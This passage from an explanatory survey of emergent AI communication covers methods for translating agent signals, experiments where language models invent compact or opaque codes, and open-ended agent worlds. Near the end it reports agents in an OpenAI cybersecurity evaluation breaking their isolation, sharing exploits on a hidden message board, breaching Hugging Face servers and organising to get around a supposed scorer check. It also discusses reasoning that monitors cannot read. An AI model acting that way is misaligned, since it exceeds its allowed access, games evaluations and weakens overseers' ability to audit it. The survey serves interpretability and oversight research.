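To test the translations, Andreas and colleagues gave a listener a translated message and two situations, and the listener had to say which one the speaker had been in. The listener was a model of a human player, which agreed with real people 83% of the time in a game about colours and 77% in games about birds and driving. These are the accuracies from *Translating Neuralese*:

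| Message | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's signal, random phrase | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent's signal, phrase people use in the same situations | 72% | 57% | 45% |
| Agent's signal, belief matching | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| Person's own words | 83% | 77% | 77% |

In the colour and bird tasks, where the speaker only had to pick out one of two items that both players could see, belief matching worked about as well as people's own words. In the driving task, it was barely better than guessing. Agents that read each other's driving signals directly were right 85% of the time, so the translation lost most of the information in the signals.

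Agents drove alongside recorded human players and received translations of the players' messages. They completed 67% of games when belief matching produced the translations and 64% when the translations were random phrases, so translation quality made little difference to the completion rate.

The method can only choose from phrases that people used while playing, so it always returns the nearest one, even when none is close. Later systems generate free text from agents' messages without parallel examples. They aren't limited to a fixed set of phrases, but *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) notes that they sometimes hallucinate details.

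### Predicting the signal from the situation

Another approach is to guess what a signal is about, then train a classifier to check the guess. Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021) did this in *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* with two agents, an oracle and a navigator. The navigator moves through simulated buildings looking for coloured cylinders. It knows the colour of its current goal but sees only what is in front of it. The oracle can't move, but it has a map of the goals and the navigator's position and heading. When navigators had to find three goals in order, they found 70% of them with the oracle's messages, 26% with no oracle and 24% with random messages.

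In one version, each message divides a weight of 1 between two words. Patel and colleagues sorted these messages into three symbols by whether the first word's weight was low, medium or high. They trained a classifier to predict the oracle's symbol from the goal's position relative to the navigator, and it was right about 89% of the time. One symbol corresponded to goals behind the navigator, another to goals close in front, and the third to goals further ahead.

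These symbols don't identify a place without the navigator's position and heading. The symbol for "further ahead" puts the goal to the north if the navigator faces north and to the south if it faces south. Someone who averaged the goal's map position over both cases might conclude that the goal was where the navigator stood. The classifier succeeded because Patel and colleagues had already converted the goal's location into the navigator's frame of reference.

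Being able to predict the symbol from the goal doesn't mean a reader can recover the goal from the symbol. The navigator sends one symbol when its goal is red, white or black and another for the other five colours, so a classifier could predict the symbol from the colour almost perfectly. But a reader who sees only the symbol still has three or five colours to choose from, and would guess correctly 25% of the time if all eight were equally common. This is the difference between signal certainty and target certainty in the simulations by Główka and colleagues. The oracle can presumably use such an ambiguous symbol because its map shows which goals are present.

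Patel and colleagues also tested whether the navigator used the messages. When the goal was visible, replacing the oracle's messages with random ones didn't affect performance. When they added a wrong goal to the building but not to the oracle's map, the share of goals found fell to 29%, apparently because the navigator relied on its camera instead of the oracle. The oracle uses two of its three symbols mostly for goals in front of the navigator, so those symbols are often redundant, though they may still help when a wall hides the goal. The classifier only models what the oracle sends, so it could not have shown whether the navigator uses the messages.

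### Extracting rules automatically

Classifiers test guesses that an investigator has already made. Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD), which Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) describe in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, searches for the patterns itself. Its input is a set of messages and a list of labelled properties for the image that each message describes. The investigator can add derived properties, such as whether both shapes in an image are filled. The algorithm then works as follows:

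1. Group the messages by the value of one property, for example all messages about images whose first shape is a circle.
2. Within each group, find the positions where every message has the same symbol.
3. If several positions vary together, record their symbols as a combination.
4. Discard positions that have the same symbol in every group, since they can't distinguish anything.

Vanderplaetse and colleagues first tried it on drawings of two shapes. There were five kinds of shape and four ways of placing one relative to the other, making 100 combinations. The messages were ten symbols long, but in one set of agents, seven of the ten symbols never changed. ASRD found these patterns in the other three:

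| Shapes in the image | Variable symbols |
|---|---|
| Two hollow circles | 12, any, any |
| Hollow squares or crosses | 12, 10, any |
| Two filled squares | any, any, 10 |
| Two filled circles | any, 10, 10 |
| One filled square, one filled circle | 10, 10, 10 |

The last rule shows why derived properties are useful. A reader can learn from these messages that both shapes are filled, but not which is which.

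ASRD found no rule for how the shapes were placed, and Vanderplaetse and colleagues conclude that the messages didn't convey placement. They may be right, but ASRD can't establish this. A symbol that accompanied one placement 90% of the time would be informative, but ASRD would ignore it because it wasn't the same in every message. To reduce this problem, the researchers discarded any message that made up less than 15% of a speaker's messages for a combination.

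The agents in this example also communicated poorly, and listeners picked the right image only 24% of the time. Accuracy was about 95% with photographs of people, animals and round objects, but the rules were less helpful. For one speaker, each rule was a long string of symbols that stood for a single value, such as "skateboarding". Vanderplaetse and colleagues call this code holistic, meaning its messages don't break down into reusable parts, and topographic similarity was close to zero. ASRD can still list what whole messages in such a code mean, but it can't give rules for how parts combine.

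The paper lists two other weaknesses. When one property determines another, ASRD doesn't always report both. It also needs suitable labels, which are easy to define for drawings of shapes but much harder to define for photographs.

*Speaking Your Language* (2024) tackles signals about spatial relationships, for which a dataset may have no labels. Its method splits messages into segments and counts how often each segment $s$ occurs with each possible meaning $y$. It scores the pairs by normalised pointwise mutual information:

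$$\text{NPMI}(s, y) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(s, y)}{p(s)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(s, y)}$$

The score is 1 if the two always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike ASRD, this method can detect a tendency that has exceptions, but the investigator must still supply the possible meanings.

### One signal with two uses

Treating whatever a signal correlates with as its meaning can lead to mistakes, even when the code is perfectly regular. For example, in the two-object game from the previous section, the other object differs from the target in either colour or shape. Suppose the sender uses "k" for a red target and "m" for a blue one when the colours differ, but "k" for a triangle and "m" for a circle when the shapes differ. The receiver sees both objects and always picks the target.

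An investigator who pools all the rounds will find that "k" goes with the red triangle half the time, the red circle a quarter of the time and the blue triangle a quarter of the time. The investigator might translate "k" as "red triangle", the most common target, or as "anything but a blue circle", which covers every case. The sender never means either. A reader who used the second translation would be right only 75% of the time, because half the time both objects fit it and the reader has to guess.

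NPMI gives a similarly muddled result until the investigator separates the two kinds of round:

| | All rounds | Colours differ | Shapes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "k" and red | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| "k" and triangle | 0.41 | 0 | 1 |

With only colour and shape as properties, ASRD would find no rules in this code, since neither red objects nor triangles always get the same signal. If the investigator added "red triangle" as a derived property, ASRD would find that red triangles always get "k", which is true but misleading. It would find the real rule only if one of the properties was which feature differed.

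Belief matching takes account of the objects in view, but it can still produce a poor translation. Suppose people playing this game say "red" or "blue" when the colours differ and "triangle" or "circle" when the shapes differ. The formula counts only situations in which both the signal and the phrase might occur. People say "red" only when the colours differ, and in those rounds "red" and "k" lead to the same belief, so the mismatch is zero. The mismatch for "triangle" is also zero. A dictionary with one phrase per signal can include only one of them, so the reader has to guess in half the rounds. Andreas and colleagues recognise that an agent's strategy can be a "context-weighted mixture" of several human ones, but a single dictionary entry can't express that.

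The solution is to translate each kind of round separately, which requires recording the feature that distinguishes them. An investigator who doesn't know what to record can still notice that something is missing, because the receiver is right every time, while a reader who has the translation and sees the same objects is right only 75% of the time.

### Words built to be looked up

Engineers can avoid some of this decoding by designing agents whose words come with definitions. Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*, did this for agents that perceive objects through numerical sensors. Each agent links a word to a prototype, which has a typical value and a spread for each sensor, plus a weight for how much that sensor matters to the word.

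The agents start with no words. In each round, a speaker tries to draw a hearer's attention to one object in a scene, favouring attributes that distinguish it from the others. The speaker then reveals the intended object, and both agents adjust their prototypes. After a million rounds, communication succeeded about 99.6% of the time on each of three datasets (geometric objects, wines and credit card transactions).

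The word "demoxu" weighted only three sensors, all measuring area, and its typical values were low. Agents used it mainly for small objects. "Zapose" depended only on residual sugar, and agents used it for medium-sweet wines. An investigator still has to write the English gloss, but can base it on the agent's own definition instead of inferring everything from usage.

A word can have a readable definition and still be hard for people to understand. "Bogezi" referred to a kind of card transaction and had a precise prototype, with a typical value of 0.757 on a single feature. But that feature was a principal component, a statistical combination of the original data with no everyday name. Botoko Ekila and colleagues describe the word as transparent but not interpretable by humans. An engineer can predict when an agent will use it without being able to explain what it means.

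The team's approach appears to work on many kinds of data. Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026) reported in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that researchers in Brussels and Namur tested it on 37 datasets, including exoplanet measurements and images of birds and faces. The agents developed working vocabularies whose words people could trace back to sensor data.

Each agent in the 2024 study builds its own prototypes, so the population shares words but not necessarily definitions. Agents with different sensors still communicated well, so two agents could use the same word successfully while basing it on different measurements. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that most studies don't check whether agents that coordinate also share interpretations. An investigator can compare the agents' prototypes directly, but one agent's dictionary may not be accurate for another.

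An outsider who knows the prototype for "Demoxu" can tell that the target is probably small, but still has to see the other objects in the scene to identify it. The method also works only for agents that engineers build with prototypes from the start. Price and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* that language models also coin names for things. But these models don't keep a list of prototypes that an investigator could look up.

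## Experiments in which language models shorten or change their language

The agents in the earlier simulations mostly began with signals that meant nothing. Language models already know English, mathematical notation, common abbreviations and programming languages, so two of them can understand each other from the first message. Experiments can therefore compare their later messages with ordinary English and look for what makes the models move away from it. Language models can also propose a convention in words and agree on it, which the simulated agents couldn't do.

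A model can shorten "The target is the red triangle" by leaving out what the context supplies ("the red one") or by replacing the words with an agreed signal ("k").

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text, and distinguishes two properties that language suited to a task might have. Language is efficient if it conveys the relevant information more concisely, and covert if the agents can interpret it but outside observers can't. "The red one" is more efficient than a full description of an object, but an observer who can see the objects would still understand it. A cipher as long as the original text would be covert without being efficient. Message length is therefore a poor measure of how hard a message is for an outsider to read.

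### The alien patient

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) introduced a platform for studying how language changes among AI agents. In its main scenario, a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours, has fallen dangerously ill on Earth. A stranger is with the patient but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, so calls a doctor (Schmidt Sciences, *AI agents evolve their own languages*, 2026). The doctor has the expertise but depends on the stranger to report the symptoms and how the Veyru responds to treatment. Information has to travel in both directions, unlike in Lewis's signalling game.

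The Veyru gets worse if the two take too long to communicate. The agents repeat the task over many rounds. Between rounds, they can have a "postmortem", in which they discuss what happened and agree on conventions. By default, they can't run code or interact with anything outside the simulation.

The agents began in plain English. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news article about the project, describes an instruction that started as a full English sentence and had shrunk to "@D8fB" several rounds later. The other agent still understood it and acted on it. In one of GlossoGen's several other scenarios, a game of Spot the Differences, agents under pressure also developed their own language.

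The penalty in the simulations by Główka and colleagues applied to vocabulary, so agents could reduce the penalty by giving one signal several meanings. Time pressure gives a Veyru's doctor a reason to prefer short messages, but these don't have to be ambiguous. If each of the four characters after the @ sign in "@D8fB" can be an upper-case letter, a lower-case letter or a digit, there are $62^4$ possible strings, or almost 15 million, which is probably far more than the doctor needs. The agents could have a separate string for every instruction, in which case an outsider would need only a glossary. They could also leave out details that the last few messages had settled, and then the outsider would need those messages too. The outsider can't tell from the string alone which kind of code it belongs to.

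### What it took for a new language to appear

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues identified three essential conditions: pressure to communicate efficiently, strong underlying models, and access to the postmortem. According to the news article, only the most capable current models developed new languages.

The need for a postmortem suggests that time pressure and repeated practice weren't enough in this task. The pairs of people studied by Winters and colleagues gradually stopped mentioning colour without discussing it, but dropping a detail is a small step that one person can try alone. If a doctor replaces a whole sentence with an arbitrary string, the stranger won't know what to do, and the patient may deteriorate while they sort it out, so it is much safer to introduce the string between rounds.

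Talebirad and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their pairs of language models were more accurate when they had a shared table of past successes.

Schmidt Sciences emphasises that nobody told the agents to write in code and that they had no need to hide anything from onlookers. The messages therefore became opaque without any motive to conceal, as in the earlier models. But the researchers' task favoured short messages and gave the agents a place to agree on them, so the results don't show that agents will abandon English in ordinary work, where messages may carry no such time penalty.

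The post compares these results with an incident during a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI agents got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared exploits and developed shorthands on a hidden message board. That case is harder to interpret because the board was hidden, so the agents may have developed the shorthands to be brief, to avoid notice, or both.

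### A new language or encoded English?

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the languages were compositional and morphologically productive, so they were more than lists of code words. Users of a morphologically productive language can build new words from smaller parts by rule, as English speakers did when they turned "google" into "googling".

However, encoded English can also have these properties. If "R2" means "flash the red light twice" and "B3" means "flash the blue light three times", someone who knows both can work out "R3" without having seen it, so the code is compositional. But it still uses the initials of English words, and each part translates directly into English. Better evidence of a new language would be units with no simple English equivalent, or rules for combining them that English doesn't have. For example, a single suffix might mean both that a symptom is getting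 worse and that the last treatment should be repeated at half strength.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that the languages differ so much from the models' usual English that humans cannot understand them. "@D8fB" looks nothing like English, but it replaced an English sentence, so its meaning can presumably be put into English. The evidence for new forms and rules is therefore stronger than the evidence for new meanings.

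The paper's abstract doesn't specify what information these humans would have. Nobody could interpret "@D8fB" from the string alone. A reader who has the patient's symptoms and the treatment that followed each message has a better chance. One who also has the postmortems may be able to look up the meaning, provided the agents discussed their conventions in ordinary English. Failure by that last reader would be a much stronger result, because it would mean that the meaning was missing from the record or too complicated for a person to follow.

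### How newcomers learned the language

New agents could learn an existing language from usage alone, without holding a postmortem to agree on it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that newcomers took an active role in learning it. Weaker models that couldn't develop their own language could also learn one that stronger models had developed.

Developers who monitor such agents often trust a weaker model more than the strong one it oversees. If the weaker model could learn the strong agents' language, it might translate their messages or raise an alarm. But the newcomers could try out a message and see what happened, while a monitor can only read the messages other agents send. A newcomer may also learn to respond correctly without being able to explain the language to a person.

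Stengel-Eskin and colleagues see in these results the potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones worked out. Previously, only humans had shown this. It requires generations to improve a language and pass on the improvements, as well as pass on the language itself, so the researchers are right to claim only the potential for it.

### Symbolic languages selected for short, correct answers

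Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, applied pressure on length much more directly. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes out before it answers. Models produce this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each additional token takes time. Pei and colleagues asked models to invent more compact languages for this reasoning and kept the languages that worked best.

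Each language has a "card" that lists its symbols, grammar and rules of use. The procedure for developing the cards goes like this:

1. Show a model worked examples and ask it to design a language that uses as few tokens as possible without harming its reasoning.
2. Have the model answer new questions in each candidate language, and record whether it was right and how many tokens it used.
3. Pick out the correct answers that used the fewest tokens.
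4. Give these answers to the model, along with the cards behind them, and ask it to refine or combine the languages.
5. Copy the best languages unchanged into the next generation, and repeat with another set of questions.

The final tests used the fifth generation. For each question, a model chose one or more languages, and on harder questions it could pass the working from one round to the next. The models' weights never changed.

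The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. "Sketch-of-Thought" is an existing method that prompts a model to write brief notes in a style designed by people.

| Test | Ordinary reasoning | Sketch-of-Thought | Evolved languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 90.9%, 243 tokens | 90.3%, 107 tokens | 91.2%, 89 tokens |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 87.2%, 878 tokens | 81.3%, 294 tokens | 86.8%, 257 tokens |
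| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 49.1%, 1,085 tokens | 45.2%, 228 tokens | 47.7%, 228 tokens |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 46.1%, 4,234 tokens | 38.0%, 2,637 tokens | 43.7%, 2,361 tokens |

Pei and colleagues summarise the reduction as three to six times fewer tokens. In their full results, which cover 28 combinations of four models and seven tests, the reduction ranges from 1.6 to 5.0 times, with a median of 2.8. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary reasoning in 21 combinations and fell by more than a point in the other seven. The four largest drops, of 2.4 to 3.7 points, were all in competition mathematics.

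It's less clear that the symbols caused the result. The evolved languages went through several rounds of selection on questions with known answers, while Sketch-of-Thought is a fixed method. The comparisons include PromptBreeder, which evolves instructions in English, but its answers were almost as long as ordinary reasoning (235 tokens compared with 248 on GSM8K). A fairer comparison would evolve plain English instructions with the same reward for brevity. If those did equally well, the selection would explain the result, and there would be little reason to give up readable text.

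Programs are another useful comparison because they are compact and many people can already read them. When Qwen3-8B wrote programs for other software to run, it scored 92.1% on GSM8K with 113 tokens, while the evolved languages scored 92.8% with 90. On MATH-500, the programs were slightly more accurate (88.1% versus 86.8%) but used more tokens (375 versus 257). So, at least for mathematics, existing documented languages can provide much of the token saving.

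### Why a denser language saves tokens

Pei and colleagues explain the saving with a lower bound on the number of tokens. Suppose a question has $n$ possible answers, the uncertainty about the right one is $H$ bits, and the model may be wrong with probability $\delta$. If a token can reveal at most $\kappa$ bits about the answer, then

$$\text{expected tokens} \ge \frac{H - h_2(\delta) - \delta\log_2(n-1)}{\kappa}$$

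where $h_2(\delta)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\delta$. (If the numerator is negative, the bound is zero.) For a question with four equally likely answers and a target accuracy of 90%, the numerator is $2 - 0.47 - 0.16 = 1.37$ bits. At 0.01 bits per token, the model needs at least 137 tokens on average. At 0.05 bits per token, the minimum falls to about 27.

A better language raises $\kappa$. The bound relies on the same kind of reasoning as the entropy argument by Piantadosi and colleagues. A particular question normally has one right answer, so the answer's entropy is strictly zero, and the bound is informative only if $H$ stands for the solver's uncertainty before solving the problem. The bound also has no term for who can read the tokens, so it gives no reason to expect that an efficient language must be opaque.

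The messages can be short because the model has a lot of shared context to draw on. The language's rules are on a card of 500 to 2,000 tokens, which the model has to read before it can use the language. Pei and colleagues leave this reading out of their main token count because models process input faster than they generate text and can store a card for reuse, though they also report a measure that includes it. On GSM8K, the evolved languages save Qwen3-8B 154 tokens per answer. With a 500-token card, this is a net saving only if reading a token takes less than about 31% of the effort of generating one. With a 2,000-token card, the threshold is about 8%.

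### Inventing a language on request

The models in this study had 8 billion or 32 billion parameters, small by current standards, yet they produced usable languages. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that new languages required the strongest models. The two results are compatible, because Pei and colleagues explicitly asked for a language, generated hundreds of candidates and discarded the bad ones. GlossoGen's agents had to notice for themselves that a code would help and then agree on it with a partner. Weaker models may have been able to write a compact notation but lacked the initiative or coordination to adopt one.

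Pei and colleagues also had models use languages that other models had developed. Each model was most accurate with its own languages. A weaker model lost only a little accuracy with a stronger model's languages, while a stronger model lost more with a weaker model's. This agrees with GlossoGen's finding that weaker models can use what stronger ones invent, though here the model using the language always had the card and didn't need to learn from examples.

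Pei and colleagues stress that the models already know human language, mathematical notation and technical abbreviations, and that selection reshapes these habits. The surviving languages keep features such as variable assignments, markers for subgoals and short operators, and drop the narrative between them. Some are rigid and machine-like, while others are closer to English. Most seem better described as encoded English and mathematics than as new languages.

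The term "communication" also slightly overstates what happens. On an easy question, one model usually writes its working in one language and then gives the answer, so only that model reads the working. Separate calls exchange messages only when a question takes several rounds.

### Names that spread without discussion

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied language models that had no need to be brief and could not discuss their choices. They put the models in groups of 24 to 200 and repeatedly paired them at random. Each member of a pair chose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from the same list. Both earned a reward if the names matched. Otherwise, both received a penalty and saw the other's choice. The models remembered only their own last few rounds and were not told that they belonged to a group.

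A single name eventually dominated the population, even though agents were rewarded only for matching within each pair, whichever name they chose. A name that happens to be slightly more common is more likely to produce a match, which gives agents a reason to choose it again, so small differences grow. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) also lists the development of social conventions among the things that groups of tens of agents can do.

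Ashery and colleagues found that some populations favoured particular names even when individual agents showed no preference, so testing one agent alone wouldn't have predicted the group's choice. They also found that a small committed minority could switch a whole population to another name. A glossary of a group's conventions can therefore go out of date quickly.

These names didn't stand for anything, so the experiment shows how agents can agree on a signal but not how the signal acquires a meaning. Price and colleagues come closer to showing the latter by studying labels for featureless objects. Separate populations settled on different labels.

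### An earlier test with artificial languages

*Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024) tested whether language models could learn and use an artificial language, which was still an open question at the time. The words initially had no internal structure, so similar objects didn't have similar names. The models learned the words and then used them with each other in a referential game, in which one player has to indicate an object to the other.

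The languages acquired some structure as the models learned and used them, and pairs of models could communicate successfully. The researchers also passed languages down through generations, with each new model learning from the output of the last. As in experiments with people, this made the languages easier to learn, but some of the vocabularies degenerated in ways that human ones don't. A language has fewer words to learn if several objects share a word, but the listener has to rely more on context.

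The languages changed because of how models learn and reproduce words, without a reward for brevity or an agreement among the models on grammar. Researchers supplied the original words, so the experiment couldn't show whether models would depart from English on their own. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because GlossoGen's agents have done so.

### What a reader could recover

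These experiments produced conventions in different ways, and a reader would need different records to make sense of them.

| Study | What drove the change | How the conventions formed | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Time pressure | Repeated rounds, with discussion in between | The discussions, or many rounds with their outcomes |
| Pei and colleagues | Selection for short, correct answers | A model wrote the rules on request | The card |
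| Ashery and colleagues | Reward for matching | Repeated pairings | Recent choices |
| Kouwenhoven and colleagues | Learning and use | Models reshaped words they were given | An up-to-date list of words and objects |

The full history is enough to interpret the naming game, because the only thing to recover is which name the group uses. The artificial languages require a table of how often each word appeared with each object and a list of the objects present, the same records needed for the simulated agents' codes.

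The symbolic languages are the best documented. Their cards are at most 2,000 tokens long, short enough for a person to read, and contain the rules, so readers don't have to infer them. The experiments that Pei and colleagues list measure models' accuracy and token use, but none tests whether people can follow the working. The tests with swapped models show that a different model can use a card with some loss of accuracy, but they don't show that a person could check the reasoning.

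Pei and colleagues acknowledge that compact reasoning may be harder to audit, and they suggest that a smaller model could write an explanation for people. This would help only if the explanation matched the reasoning. A person who couldn't read the original couldn't check this directly, so someone would first have to test the explanations against reasoning whose meaning is already known.

The newcomers in GlossoGen come closest to testing whether a reader could recover the meaning of messages from the record. They show that another model can learn a language from its use, at least by taking part. The platform records everything and lets researchers replay experiments, so they could give the same messages to readers with different amounts of background. Some readers would see only the messages, some would also see the patient's state, and others would see the entire log, including the postmortems.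 Comparing their accuracy would show how much of the difficulty in understanding the messages comes from missing context and how much from the code.

However, the log has to go back far enough to include the agents' discussion of what their messages mean. Newcomers who have learned a language from use can continue with it after the agents that invented it have gone. A log that starts at that point would contain messages but no such discussion, and the reader would have to work out the conventions from how agents respond.

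## What agents' messages look like over weeks of open-ended interaction

Most of the agents described so far repeated one small task many times, in a setting that researchers had designed around it. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluations of AI agents are too much like exams, because they set a discrete task in a clean environment and score it after minutes or hours, while agents in real use may run for weeks or months. Watching agents for that long gives a more realistic picture of how they write to each other. It also makes the role of context harder to measure, because nobody can list in advance everything the agents might mean.

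### Eight simulated towns

Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence, a New York company that released a larger study, *Emergence World 2*, in September 2026. Fernández de Lis (2026) reports in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* that the study put ten agents in each of eight simulated worlds for 16 days. Seven worlds each used a single model (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Medium 3.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Grok 4.3 or Qwen 3.7 Max), and the eighth used a mixture. The agents could visit more than 34 locations, read real news and use over 120 tools.

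According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a blog post about the study, the agents also voted, amended their own constitution, earned and spent an internal currency, and had reputations they could damage. They made more than 850,000 model calls, an average of over 600 per agent per day, so they had many chances to form habits within even a few days.

Nobody instructed these agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it, as Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out. (The GlossoGen agents, by contrast, had to be quick to save a patient.) They coined expressions anyway, and people worked out what several of them meant:

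| Expression | Agents that used it | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ledger remembers who" | Mistral | Your actions will count for or against you later | Nearly 5,000 |
| "Cold read" | Mixed world | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |
| "Name-first" | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 |
| "Clean null" | GPT | A verified absence of a signal, which counts as evidence | 863 |
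| "Forge-smith" | DeepSeek | An agent that builds tools for others | Not reported |

Four of the five are about trust and checking, which makes sense in a town where agents have reputations. They are also close to existing English. Scientists call a finding of no effect a "null result", and actors give a "cold reading" of a script they haven't seen before. A reader seeing "clean null" in a sentence might guess most of its meaning, but probably not that someone must have verified the absence.

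### Who couldn't understand the messages?

The study's most widely reported result is the share of messages that researchers could not understand. Within the first few days, it rose to nearly 55% in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world and over 40% in the Claude world. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek world and stayed below 5% for almost the whole experiment in the Qwen and Mistral worlds. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day.

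These percentages mean little without knowing who the readers were and what else they had read. Fernández de Lis attributes the judgement to "the researchers", and SmarterArticles attributes it to "human reviewers". Neither description makes clear whether they saw each message alone or with the conversation around it, how many of them judged each message, or how often they agreed. A failure rate of 55% would not be very surprising if they saw isolated messages, since a stranger would struggle with many office chats read that way. It would be much more worrying if they had the whole log, because it would suggest that the log doesn't contain what a reader needs.

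The number of new expressions a population coins also seems to be a poor guide to how hard its messages are to understand. The most repeated expression in the table, "ledger remembers who", came from agents running on Mistral's model, who each used it about 31 times a day if all ten lasted the full 16 days. It apparently came from the Mistral world, where people could still follow more than 95% of the messages.

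The differences between models are hard to interpret because Emergence ran each world only once. The Gemini world might have been opaque because of something about Gemini, or because one agent with an unusual style happened to gain influence early. Emergence's earlier study suggests that some outcomes may recur. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that this study also included a world for an older Grok model, and that the world lost all ten of its agents within four days. There is no similar second run for comparing opacity.

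Emergence built the simulation, ran it and analysed the results, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. Verdict, a business news site, describes it as an agentic AI startup and reports that its work highlights a need for stronger guardrails on agents. According to SmarterArticles, as of late September the company had published the worlds' configuration files and interactive replays but not the full transcripts, so outsiders could not yet check the percentages.

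### Coined names and ordinary words

A separate group has since studied coined names on a larger scale, following them through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and from Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) summarises the preprint, mentioned earlier, that Baronchelli wrote with Price and others. Most names stayed local, and a few came into wider use. On Moltbook, about half of the widely adopted names from the first fortnight reappeared in April or later, so some lasted for months.

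"Clean null" also appears in this study with nearly the same meaning, describing a claim that somebody had tested properly and that showed no effect. One agent then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. A glossary entry is not enough to understand the code, because its meaning depends on what the tool counts as a proper test. If the tool returned CLEAN_NULL after a single failed search, a reader who assumed that it required several independent checks would overestimate the evidence.

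Names also let agents do new things. An agent could build a tool and propose it to its town, and if the town voted to register it, any agent there could call it by name. Agents built 50 such tools, and 29 of them were used by at least eight of the ten agents in their town. An outsider can investigate this kind of name more easily than a metaphor, by looking at what the tool does.

An experiment in the preprint also shows more directly how ordinary words can acquire local meanings. Populations of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen gave the objects names like "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new populations, the researchers compared pairs of agents over the last 20 rounds. Two agents used the same word for an object 63% of the time if they came from the same population,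 and 16% of the time if they came from different ones.

The 16% is a generous figure because the researchers matched up the populations' objects in whatever way produced the most agreement. They did this because the objects have no features, so there is no reason one population's first object should correspond to another's. If every population had used the same six colour words in a different order, this matching would have removed the difference. Agreement stayed low, so the populations must have settled largely on different sets of words.

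The 63% rate also means that the conventions were far from complete. You would expect that rate if agents used one main word for an object about 79% of the time ($\sqrt{0.63} \approx 0.794$) and otherwise used words that nobody else did. A reader who knew every main word would then misread about a fifth of the labels.

These labels are harder to spot than a code like "@D8fB", because somebody who reads that an agent chose "the red one" will assume that the object is red. The same problem arose in an earlier experiment with agents trained on English colour names, when their use of "purple" drifted away from the colour purple. The models here developed their labels just by playing together, without the thousands of rounds of training that changed the earlier agents' networks.

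### Words on a message board

The agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 had a real task and strong reasons to coordinate. They were in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI and were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to share a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, or nearly 60 per agent.

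Agents wrote messages on the board as folder names, so each message was a string of words joined by underscores. In one request, an agent named the recipient and itself, said its own task was impossible, asked for details of the recipient's research, and ended with a label for the reply. The words were mostly English or standard technical terms, but agents had made up the names, often from their task numbers.

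The investigators first took one of these names, "PHASEONE", to be a stage in one of the agents' large projects. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit to OpenAI, more than two weeks after their first. By the end they had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. So expert readers with plenty of context can misinterpret a term made of two common English words, even when nobody has tried to disguise it. The volume of material added to the difficulty, because the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

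Two other ordinary words had local meanings:

- Agents called the evaluation's scorer "causal" because they believed it would check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether the answer was right.
- They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its answer by an unintended route, since they expected the scorer to disqualify it whatever it did later.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. "Poisoned" had a clear meaning on the board and affected what agents did (some warned newcomers not to look at their own answers), but it rested on a false belief that the agents shared and relied on. In the terms introduced earlier, this belief was an unreliable context feature. An outsider who translated "poisoned" correctly would learn what the agents thought about their situation but could be misled about the situation itself. The vocabulary also helped spread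 the mistake. When the agent that founded the board briefed a newcomer, it described the scorer as "STRICT_CAUSAL", and the newcomer began organising others to get around the supposed check.

The agents also used words such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to manage shared resources. *Seven hundred AIs hacked Hugging Face for nothing* (2026), a blog post about METR's report, explains that HOLD froze a shared resource, VETO blocked a decision and "owner" marked who was in charge of something. The dictionary meanings of these words are easy to understand, but a HOLD message is an attempt to get other agents to stop, and whether it succeeds depends on who sent it, what it applies to and whether the others go along with it. Readers can tell whether it succeeded only from the record of what happened next.

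Some terms began as descriptions and later became the names of tools. Baronchelli recounts that one agent coined RESETWATCH in a message about the agents' environment being reset, and another agent then built a system with that name to log the resets. The agents also developed conventions about where to write. One agent created a folder under its own name and invited replies inside, and according to the blog post, its neighbours copied the idea within minutes. One of these folders eventually held 124 messages.

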